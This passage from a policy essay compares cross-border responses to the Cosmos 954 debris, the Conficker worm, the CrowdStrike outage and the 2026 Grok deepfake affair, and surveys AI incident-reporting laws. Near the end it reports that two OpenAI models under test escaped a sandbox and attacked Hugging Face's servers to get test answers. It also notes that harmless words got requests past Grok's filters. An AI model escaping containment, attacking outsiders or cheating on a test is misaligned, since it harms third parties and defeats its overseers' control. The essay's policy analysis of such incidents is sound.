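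After a "high" rating, the Government Operations Centre could have warned air traffic control that debris was possible and, once the trunk had fallen, asked people under its path to look for wreckage and keep away from it. Instead, those people had to find out for themselves weeks later. The pieces were harmless, so the delay mattered little, but it could have done great harm if they had been toxic. The rating would not have saved anyone in Ituna from a falling fragment, because the forecasts were too imprecise. Less than fourteen hours before the re-entry, predictions of its time still varied by about an hour, long enough for the trunk to travel nearly two-thirds of the way around the Earth. The last forecast before it fell gave a time about ten minutes too late, an error of some 4,500 km along its path.

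The centre's rules let a commander raise the level of concern for an object of any size if it carries hazardous material or involves a treaty obligation, so a known nuclear satellite would probably have been given the highest level. But this safeguard depends on someone recognising the danger beforehand, and nobody recognised the danger the trunk posed. A reporting rule for AI that relied on a single number, such as a system's number of users, could fail in the same way even if every message arrived on time.

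Simply lowering the threshold would also mean alerts for many more objects, most of which would burn up, and officials who receive many needless alerts tend to stop reading them. Scott and colleagues therefore suggest considering an object's materials and its known history, such as the Dragon trunk's record of reaching the ground. They write that the Canadian centre adjusted its assessments after the find, but they give no new threshold, and in 2025 the armed forces were still examining what the threshold should be.

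## The Conficker worm and the CrowdStrike update

The agreements made after 1978 deal with debris and fallout that cross a border from one place, but software can already be running in a hundred countries when it fails. Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and its author kept changing it to evade the people trying to stop it. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, withdrew it after 78 minutes and apologised. Neither was a runaway system in the strict sense, because Conficker did what its author wanted and the CrowdStrike update caused an outage. But in both cases people in many countries had to stop the cause and then repair its effects, and the repair took far longer.

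### How Conficker received its orders

Four weeks before Conficker appeared, Microsoft released a patch for the Windows flaw that the worm exploited. Many owners never installed it. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version of the worm, released in late December 2008, also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords. The British, French and German armed forces found Conficker on their computers that winter.

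At first the worm did little except build a botnet, a large group of computers controlled remotely by one operator, and wait for instructions. Older botnets had checked for instructions at a few fixed internet addresses, which defenders could shut down. Each computer infected with Conficker calculated a new list of 250 addresses every day, and the worm's author could calculate the same list. The author had to register only one of those addresses to reach the infected machines, so defenders had to block all 250 every day.

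The worm accepted only instructions that carried its author's digital signature (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). Anyone else who registered one of the addresses could see infected machines connect but could not order them to delete the worm.

### Closing off the addresses

Researchers soon worked out how Conficker generated its lists of addresses, so they could predict the list for any date. The company Support Intelligence began registering 500 of the addresses a day, largely at its own expense. The security firm FireEye had tried this against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, and kept the criminals out for about two weeks, until it ran short of money and they regained control.

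A lasting block needed the registries, which keep the master list of addresses under each ending, such as .com. It also needed ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system. By coincidence, ICANN, several registries, security researchers and the FBI were due at a conference in Atlanta in early February 2009. The three companies that ran the five endings used by the worm's first version agreed to block its addresses. ICANN waived its fees. The defenders had worried about China, whose .cn ending the second version used, but the Chinese registry agreed quickly.

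This alliance became the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft announced it on 12 February and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest and conviction of the worm's author. The members directed many of the addresses to their own servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded every infected machine that connected. They kept the records at the Georgia Institute of Technology because competing companies could accept a university as neutral.

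Within weeks, the worm's author responded with a new version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 addresses a day under more than 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. The group had less than three weeks to win the help of registries in over 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to reach all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong. Some registries would not act without a court order, although the list of addresses changed daily and waiting even a day could set back the response. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Nearly all the registries eventually helped, and 1 April passed without incident.

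Each machine with the new version tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so an address the defenders missed would attract about 1 percent of those machines on a given day. The older versions tried every address on their list, so one missed address could reach all of them. In March the group failed to register two of these addresses, or three according to another passage in The Rendon Group's report, and more machines picked up the new version. In all, nearly a million computers moved to it.

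The new version could also pass files directly between infected machines, without using an address. In April the author used this route to install a program that frightened people into buying fake antivirus software. Some members of the group suspected that the 50,000 addresses had been a decoy. The blocking worked well against the older versions, which were on far more machines, but it could not fully contain the newest one.

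### What governments contributed

The Rendon Group interviewed fifteen members of the working group, most of whom had seen little help from Washington. One described the government's contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge", an exaggeration, since the FBI attended the Atlanta meeting and the government funded SRI International, a research institute whose analysis of the worm the working group relied on. But staff from US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, joined the working group's mailing list only in mid-March, although researchers had recognised the danger in December and January.

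Most members who discussed information sharing said that information went only from the group to the government. They also complained that officials had presented the group's research in classified briefings without naming its source. Without the source, an official who met the same finding in two briefings could have thought that two teams had confirmed it, when one team had done the work quickly and still needed somebody to check it.

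The fifteen people interviewed included no government officials, so this is one side's account. But President Obama came close to agreeing with it in May 2009, when he called the response to Conficker "disorganized" and said that no single agency had the responsibility or authority to match the problem. Canada was in the same position in January 1978.

The members disagreed about what governments should have done instead, and about whether fighting a worm was a government's job at all. Several warned that if the American government had led the work, it would have politicised the work with other countries. The warning deserves some weight, since the group needed favours from registries all over the world and could present itself as engineers with a shared problem.

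Members agreed more about the police, because only they could arrest the worm's author. Some members wanted changes in the law. Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar, who later led the group, wrote in a Canadian newspaper that laws against running programs on other people's computers without permission had also stopped researchers and governments from releasing a program to disable the worm.

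The report recommended an official channel for early warnings, a two-way exchange of information with governments, and two or three paid staff to keep track of the work. Most members had other jobs and did much of the work at night and at weekends. When The Rendon Group asked members what advice they would have given themselves a year earlier, the most common answer was to prepare for a longer effort. By then, some national registries had said they would stop blocking addresses for the newest version.

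### How many machines stayed infected

Blocking the addresses cut the author off from most of the infected machines, but the worm stayed on them and kept copying itself. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that owners had already cleaned. A year after its release, between five and thirteen million computers carried the older versions. The working group regarded its inability to clean these computers as its biggest failure.

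Researchers could use the sinkholes to follow those machines for years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compares 62 countries using records from February 2009 to September 2014. Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010, at from 0.01 percent to more than 1 percent of a country's broadband subscribers, with a median of 0.1 percent.

The true shares were higher, because these figures include only the machines that contacted a sinkhole in an average hour. A weekly count would have included more machines but counted many of them several times. A typical German connection received a new IP address every 24 hours, so one computer could be counted seven times in a week.

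After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by a roughly constant proportion. In the median country it followed the formula

infected machines = peak × e^(−0.009 × weeks since the peak)

The number of machines infected with Conficker fell from its peak by about 37 percent a year, halving about every 77 weeks. Nearly a million machines worldwide still had the worm after six years, although its author had abandoned them long before.

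Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had created national centres to speed up this kind of clean-up. The centres collected data on infected machines and worked with internet providers to notify the owners. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these countries removed Conficker faster than the rest. Only about half a dozen countries had such centres, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not a large one.

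Unlicensed software mattered much more. Countries where it was common had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those where it was rare, after allowing for the general level of computing development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy.

Notifying owners did not always help either. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers had ignored repeated warnings and others had been reinfected soon after removing the worm. Providers elsewhere may have seen little reason to spend money on a botnet that nobody controlled. That was short-sighted, since the same weaknesses let other criminals in. Of the internet addresses that showed infection with GameoverZeus, a more dangerous botnet, 15 percent also appeared in Conficker's records, or 6 percent when the records are compared day by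 day.

### The file that CrowdStrike sent

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors its customers' computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can detect almost everything that happens. A fault there can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually stops only that program.

The company updated Falcon in two ways. It tested new versions of the software at length and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent out small files that listed new kinds of suspicious behaviour for the software to look for. Those files did not go out in stages, and customers who had chosen an older version of Falcon also received them.

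CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of detection rule that the company introduced in February 2024. The rule type had 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The tests and the first four rules accepted anything in the last field, so the software never needed a 21st value. On 19 July the company sent out two more rules, one of which required something specific in that field. The software looked for the missing value past the end of its list, in invalid memory, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files before release missed the error because it was written to expect 21 values.

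CrowdStrike's report is the company's account of its own mistake, but it expands on an analysis of the crashes that Microsoft had already published. CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file reached 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1 percent of the total. Over those 78 minutes, that is an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. The disruption was so great because of who CrowdStrike's customers were. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* (2024) lists aviation, health care, finance, retail and emergency services among the sectors affected.

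CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small test group first and then to larger and larger groups, pausing after each step. If it had sent the faulty update to a random 1% of the same machines and taken just as long to notice the problem, about 85,000 would have crashed.

### Why the machines kept crashing

Withdrawing the file protected any computer that had not yet received it, including those switched off during the 78 minutes. It did not by itself fix computers that had already crashed, because the bad file was still on their disks. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so these computers read the file and crashed again, often before they could connect to the internet and download the replacement.

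Some computers downloaded the corrected file before they crashed again if their owners kept restarting them. CrowdStrike recommended plugging in a network cable first, because a wired connection starts faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person might also need a recovery key. For a rented cloud server, a technician could detach the virtual disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and put the disk back.

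Even a short repair adds up across so many machines. If a tenth of the 8.5 million each needed fifteen minutes of a technician's time, the repairs would take more than 210,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for a hundred people.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. It reported that the number of Windows installations online had returned to more than 97 percent of the level in the week before the failure by 24 July, and to about 99 percent by 29 July. These figures include computers that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed computers that had recovered. If half of all installations had crashed, for example, 97 percent online would mean that 6 percent of the crashed computers were still down. By 29 July the remaining gap was no larger than normal weekly variation.

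Stopping a cause and repairing its effects were therefore separate jobs that different people had to do. CrowdStrike could stop the faulty update from its own offices without anyone's permission, but its customers then had to do much of the repair, one machine at a time. Withdrawing a faulty AI model would likewise stop the cause without repairing the effects.

Repair also depends heavily on who suffers from the damage, as the contrast with Conficker shows. An airline with blank screens at its check-in desks will pay people to work all night. The owner of a computer with Conficker often noticed nothing, and the danger was mainly to other people. This probably explains much of why the CrowdStrike repair was nearly complete in ten days, while Conficker declined by 37 percent a year. An AI agent that kept working for its owner while harming strangers would be closer to Conficker in this respect,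 even if its maker was as helpful as CrowdStrike.

### How agencies shared information in 2024

Government warnings came too late to prevent any crashes, but they could still help with repairs. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, described the situation as of 11:30 a.m. Eastern time, ten hours after CrowdStrike had replaced the file. MS-ISAC (2024), a centre that shares cybersecurity information with American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, forwarded the alert by email at 12:30 p.m. In 1978, the Canadian government's warning took four days to reach the air base that would run the search.

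CISA's *JCDC’s Industry-Government Collaboration Speeds Mitigation of CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes online meetings with more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies. CrowdStrike was already a partner in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with private companies, so officials knew whom to call. Microsoft exchanged information with Google and Amazon about the effects that each saw among its cloud customers.

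Less is known about what governments told one another. In its alert on the first day, CISA mentioned "international partners" but did not name them. The cyber agencies of Canada, Britain and Australia also made public statements, but there is little public record of any exchange between Washington and Ottawa. Such an exchange may not have mattered much, because a Canadian hospital could read CrowdStrike's repair instructions as soon as an American one could. In 1978, by contrast, nearly everything Ottawa knew before the satellite crashed had come through Washington.

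Agencies could still help establish which disruptions came from which fault, since Microsoft's Azure cloud service had suffered an unrelated outage the day before. Criminals also exploited the confusion, and within days CrowdStrike had found a fake recovery manual and a fake update that installed malicious software. On 26 July CISA directed the public to the company's list of such reports. Fraudsters had also sold fake Conficker removal kits in 2009. A warning about a software failure therefore has to tell people where to find the genuine repair, a concern that did not arise with the satellite debris.

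### The two failures beside the search of 1978

| | Cosmos 954, 1978 | Conficker, from 2008 | CrowdStrike, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the operator help? | Little, and late | No, the author worked against the defenders | Yes, from the first hours |
| Did the harm keep spreading? | No, apart from some movement of small particles | Yes, for years | Not to new machines after 78 minutes |
| Who could stop the cause? | Nobody, once the satellite was out of control | Registries could block orders, but only owners could remove the worm | CrowdStrike alone |
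| Did clean-up need access to each site? | Yes, on foot or by helicopter | Yes, through each machine's owner | Often, though some repairs worked remotely |

CrowdStrike's openness saved a great deal of time. The company published a preliminary explanation within five days and a full one within eighteen, whereas Canada had waited eight weeks for Moscow's first written answers. But openness did not speed up repairs on machines that needed someone at the keyboard, and Canada would still have had to fly helicopters to each piece of debris even if Moscow had given better answers.

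Finding the damage was much easier in 2024 than in 1978. The search teams had to fly a grid over the whole strip before they knew where to send anyone, while CrowdStrike could give each customer a list of computers that had probably crashed. Conficker fell in between, because the sinkholes recorded the internet address of an infected machine, but usually only the internet provider could match that address to a customer. The customer still had to act after that.

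Control was also more divided than in 1978. Nobody had the authority over Conficker that Canada had over the search, since each registry controlled only its own part of the internet and each owner only their own machine. The working group had to persuade all of them, and when some registries lost patience, it could not make them continue. CrowdStrike alone controlled the update that caused its failure, but it had to rely on thousands of customers to repair the affected machines.

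## National responses to Grok in January 2026

In January 2026, governments on four continents acted against Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had connected to his social network, X. At users' request, Grok was editing photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis, transparent clothes or sexual poses.

People asked Grok for these images, and xAI could have switched off image editing at any time, so Grok was not a runaway system. An AI agent that did harm in several countries without being asked to would be a closer comparison, but no such case seems to have left a similar public record. The Grok affair is evidence only about how governments coordinate when one company's AI system harms people in all their countries at once.

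### Eleven days without a restriction

The most detailed chronology comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which reports the findings of a five-month investigation. People could use Grok in a chat inside X, on a separate app and website, or by writing to the @Grok account on X. That account replied in public threads, so anyone reading them could see the pictures it made.

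@Grok had been able to edit images since about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those other people had posted. Some users then found that innocent words such as "paint" or "floss" got sexual requests past the filters.

The companies told the commissioner that they learned of the problem on 28 December and began their crisis protocol that day. They introduced their first technical restrictions eleven days later, on 8 January, when xAI stopped @Grok from answering requests for sexualised images of real people and allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through it. On 14 January, xAI extended that block to the chat inside X and to the separate app.

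X Corp., which runs the network, cited the episode as proof that its protocol worked. The commissioner called the response insufficient and untimely. Staffing may explain part of the delay. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### Counting the images

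The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. That period runs from the day after the companies noticed the problem to the day of the first restrictions. On this estimate, Grok generated an average of about 270,000 such images for each day of delay.

Other estimates are lower but of the same order of magnitude. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. News reports of more than 6,000 an hour imply at least 144,000 a day.

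Computer Weekly reports that AI Forensics, a research group in Paris, collected a sample of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 percent of the images showed people in "minimal attire". About 2 percent of the images, or 400, showed people who looked 18 or younger.

Such a sample doesn't show who had consented. A picture of someone in a swimsuit may show the person who asked for it, or a person who doesn't exist, so the totals overstate the number of images made without consent. However, outsiders could see little of what people made privately with the separate app.

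X Corp. told the Canadian commissioner that by 6 March it had removed 126 illegal or non-consensual posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI had no reliable way to produce a count for the Grok app. If even one in a thousand of the estimated 3 million images showed a Canadian, that would be 3,000 images, so the 126 removals probably reflect how many people complained more than how many were harmed.

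### Blocks in days, investigations in months

Malaysia's communications regulator was one of the first authorities to write to the companies. It sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding effective safeguards, and X Corp. replied on 7 and 9 January, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Malaysia blocks Grok AI over sexual content and misuse* (2026). In its replies, X Corp. relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator found this inadequate and blocked Grok on 11 January.

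Indonesia had blocked Grok the day before. Michigan Public (2026) quotes an Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, as saying that initial findings showed Grok had no effective safeguards against pornographic images based on photos of Indonesian residents. The German broadcaster DW describes the two countries as the first in the world to ban access to Grok. The Philippines followed on 16 January.

Britain moved more slowly. Its online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until the 9th to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on the 12th (Ofcom, 2026). California, Canada and the European Union opened their own investigations over the following two weeks.

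| Government | Main steps in January | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | First notice on the 3rd, block on the 11th | Lifted the block on 23 January |
| Indonesia | First step on the 7th, block on the 10th | Restored access on 1 February, with conditions |
| Philippines | Block on the 16th | Lifted the block on 21 January |
| Britain | First contact on the 5th, investigation on the 12th | Investigation open, no provisional decision |
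| California | Investigation on the 14th | Unclear |
| Canada | Investigation on the 15th | Found a violation on 11 June, matter not resolved |
| European Union | Investigation on the 26th | Undecided |

The three blocks lasted 5, 12 and 22 days. Two of the investigations were still open after more than ten months, mainly because the investigators had to meet more legal requirements. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's answer before it can fine anyone, and only a court can order British internet providers to block a site.

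British law also had a gap. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Online Safety Act covers images that users share or find through a search. It generally does not cover images that a chatbot creates for one person in private. Pornographic images are an exception, but the service only has to check users' ages. Ofcom could therefore investigate X but not the creation of illegal images in xAI's separate app. The Canadian commissioner could examine both under privacy law.

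### What governments told one another

Most of these governments seem to have acted separately. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within a day of each other, but Malaysia had been pressing the companies for a week, and each country gave its own reasons. Officials in the two capitals may have spoken beforehand, but the timing alone does not show that they did, since both had been reading the same news.

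Britain came closest to organising a joint response. The Canadian Press (2026) cited a report in *The Telegraph* that Britain was gathering international support and that Canada shared its concerns. On 11 January, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, denied that his government was considering a ban, though his spokesperson said it was in discussions "with allied governments". No public joint measure followed. Canada's privacy commissioner opened his own investigation on 15 January.

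There is better evidence of cooperation within countries than between them. Ofcom was in close contact with the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, which began its own investigation on 3 February. In Brazil, the data regulator, the consumer authority and federal prosecutors agreed on joint recommendations, according to IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban*.

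The European Union was the only place where several countries had a formal leader. Its 27 member states did not have to negotiate over who would take charge, because the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, had settled it. The European Commission prepared its case with the Irish media regulator because X has its European base in Ireland (Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*). Once the Commission opened proceedings under the act, national authorities lost their power to enforce it over the same suspected breaches (Politis' *'X' Rated*).

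Even so, the Commission led only the investigation under that law. Paris prosecutors searched X's French offices on 3 February as part of a criminal investigation, and Ireland's data protection authority opened a separate inquiry the same month. Three European authorities could therefore question X about the same pictures.

Governments had less need to warn one another than in 1978, because anyone with an account on X could see what @Grok was producing. But the companies' answers to regulators were private. By 7 January, two days before Ofcom's deadline, Malaysia had a reply from X Corp. that relied on user reports. Ofcom could have used that reply to ask a more precise question, but it is not known whether Ofcom ever saw it.

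### Protection that depended on the user's location

In mid-January xAI announced that @Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. CKPG Today's *Federal privacy commissioner looking into sexualized deepfakes on X platform* reports that xAI also promised to "geoblock" content that broke local law, meaning it would withhold the content from users in places where it was illegal. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes this as a promise to stop "undressing" images where that is illegal. What users could do with Grok therefore depended partly on the law where they were.

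Geoblocking is poorly suited to this harm. If a man in a country with no law against such images uploads a photograph of a woman in Leeds, a geoblock based on British law does not stop him from making such an image from it. At most, it hides the result from people in Britain, while his friends and her relatives abroad can still see it. When Ofcom opened its investigation, it noted that the Online Safety Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

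The national blocks had the same weakness. Indonesia could stop people in Indonesia from using Grok, but people elsewhere could still use it to edit photographs of Indonesians. Only a worldwide restriction would have protected them, and no single government could be sure xAI would obey an order to impose one.

### Why xAI changed course

xAI introduced its limit on non-paying users on 8 January, two days before the first block, according to the Canadian commissioner's chronology. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) presents the limit as a response to the bans in Malaysia and Indonesia, which does not fit these dates.

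Pressure from regulators is still a plausible cause. The first restrictions came one day before Ofcom's deadline and on the day of Malaysia's second notice. The wider restrictions of 14 January followed two national blocks and the start of the British investigation, and California announced its own investigation the same day. Bad publicity was growing throughout, so outsiders cannot say how much each contributed. The companies say both steps came out of the crisis protocol they had begun in December.

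The effects of the blocks were clearer afterwards. Indonesia restored access only after X Corp. committed in writing to follow Indonesian law (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access*, 2026). Even then, the ministry called the resumption conditional and "under strict supervision" (The Jakarta Post, *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images*, 2026).

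Canada had less leverage because its privacy commissioner could not himself order the companies to suspend Grok's image tool. He recommended that they suspend it until they could show that their safeguards worked, but they replied that this was not warranted. They also maintained that users bore the main responsibility for what they generated, which he rejected because the companies had built the tool and ran it as a business. They accepted his other recommendations, including yearly outside audits, and promised him quarterly reports. In a statement on the findings, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) asked Parliament for the power to fine companies and issue binding orders.

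A promise to a regulator did not guarantee a working safeguard. AI Forensics found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire fell from more than half at the end of December to nearly 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Most of that drop must have come before the wider restrictions could take effect. X Corp. reported that violations had fallen by about half but did not give the commissioner the starting number.

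Some people kept finding ways around the limits. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that such images were still on the platform. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters tests in which Grok made sexualised images even after users said the people in them did not consent.

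### The cases still open in December

In February and March, Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts, in what Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists as a behavioural audit. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator found accounts without an age check could reach pornography in some circumstances, and that X fixed this after Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation, which now concentrates on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent.

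Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under state consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users, and that charging for image generation "simply made that generation profitable". It also alleges that X misled the public in January about how far the restrictions went, because people could still make such images in the separate app. xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, answered that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. It has also sued users it accuses of making such images.

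A new European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make people in photographs appear undressed, began to apply on 2 December 2026 as part of the AI Act. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its service, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". This argument is strong for X but weaker for a separate app that nobody uses to share pictures with other users, a case that Ofcom found British law did not cover. When Vergnolle wrote on 3 December, the Commission had been investigating for more than ten months and had still not decided whether X broke the law.

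## Who must be told when an AI system fails

None of the main AI reporting laws in Europe and North America requires anyone to warn a foreign government that an AI system has failed, apart from EU members' obligations to one another. That mattered little in the Grok affair, because anyone with an account on X could see the pictures. A faulty agent works inside mailboxes and bank accounts, where outsiders cannot see it. A foreign government would learn of the fault only if someone who knew about it chose to report it, and Ottawa was in much the same position in January 1978.

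### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The model's provider | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | The EU may share, under a confidentiality agreement |
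| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (in practice from December 2027) | The same | The system's provider | Authority of the member state where it happened | 2, 10 or 15 days | The same |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Developer of a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an authority such as the police if lives are in danger | No provision |
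| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same four | Developer of a frontier model | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours to the police or a safety agency if lives are in danger | No provision |
| Canada (privacy law only) | Breach of personal data with a real risk of significant harm | Organisation in control of the data | Privacy Commissioner | As soon as feasible | The commissioner may share, under a written arrangement |

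The EU AI Act deals separately with AI models and with the systems that companies build on them. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. The act sets no fixed deadline, but a code of practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it must report serious incidents but is not bound by those deadlines.

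The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the news site Forkast, systems in sensitive uses such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's analysis of the original proposal, describes a delay to Chapter III of the act. The duty to report incidents with high-risk systems is in another chapter, so it was not formally postponed. But Chapter III also contains the test for what counts as high-risk, and until that test applies, the duty covers almost nothing. The amendment left the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models in place.

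Some of the authorities that should receive the reports did not exist either. Forkast reports that by June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities the act requires. Existing authorities must pass reports of serious incidents to the Commission immediately, which makes the EU the only place where a government must share what it knows with a larger group.

California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Their reports can be very short. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, and companies may black out trade secrets even in the copies that legislators see,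 as CalMatters (2025) explained. The state may also send the reports to the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), so a report filed in California could reach the Canadian government if the US government forwarded it. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

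New York's RAISE Act sets a much tighter deadline of 72 hours. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

Canada has no AI-specific duty to report failures, because its federal AI bill lapsed in 2025. Its privacy law would probably cover an agent that forwarded private emails to strangers, but not one that paid invoices twice.

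### A breach that these laws may have missed

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, while the other was unreleased. The incident happened during a test, not in a product in wide use, but it shows AI agents harming an outsider without being asked to.

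OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the definition of a critical safety incident shared by laws in California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm. Depending on the kind, that means at least an injury, or harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models deceived the company or simply used every means they could find.

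Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the law gets the order wrong. A government needs a report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or has become more dangerous, but the developer has to report only if both are already true.

Even if California's law had applied, its deadline would have made a report nearly useless. The attack began on 9 July. If OpenAI had discovered the breach that day, it could have waited until 24 July to file, three days after it disclosed the breach publicly. The EU code's five-day deadline would have been more useful, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the European rules may not cover the unreleased model, which carried out most of the attack.

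The damage thresholds would also exclude many failures of ordinary agents. A faulty agent that paid $1,000 invoices twice would have to do so more than a million times in a single incident to exceed a billion dollars in damage. By then, the businesses that had lost the money would have told their governments.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Three federal bills would create a new regulator in the US Commerce Department, and at least two of them explicitly require incident reports. Under the July version of Rep. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports too (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The summary defines incidents to include theft of a model's files and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face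 breach would have had a better chance of qualifying. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.

The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own reporting duties. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, as do the other two bills, according to Hashim and colleagues. One failure could then require separate reports to California, New York, the US federal government and the European Union, each with its own definition and deadline.

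The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies mainly on requiring developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Officials would then already know something about the model, which would help them understand a warning, but they would still need to be told if a fault appeared months after release.

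The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a narrower bill, has a more practical trigger than any of these. It would give developers seven days to report behaviour such as an attempt to evade human oversight or circumvent safeguards. They would have to report once they reasonably believed it had happened, even if it had caused no damage. But the act would not cover the agent that misreads invoices, because its error isn't an attempt to evade anyone.

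Other proposals address what happens after a failure. U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to improve the tracking of AI incidents. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposed board to examine such failures.

### Who would notice first

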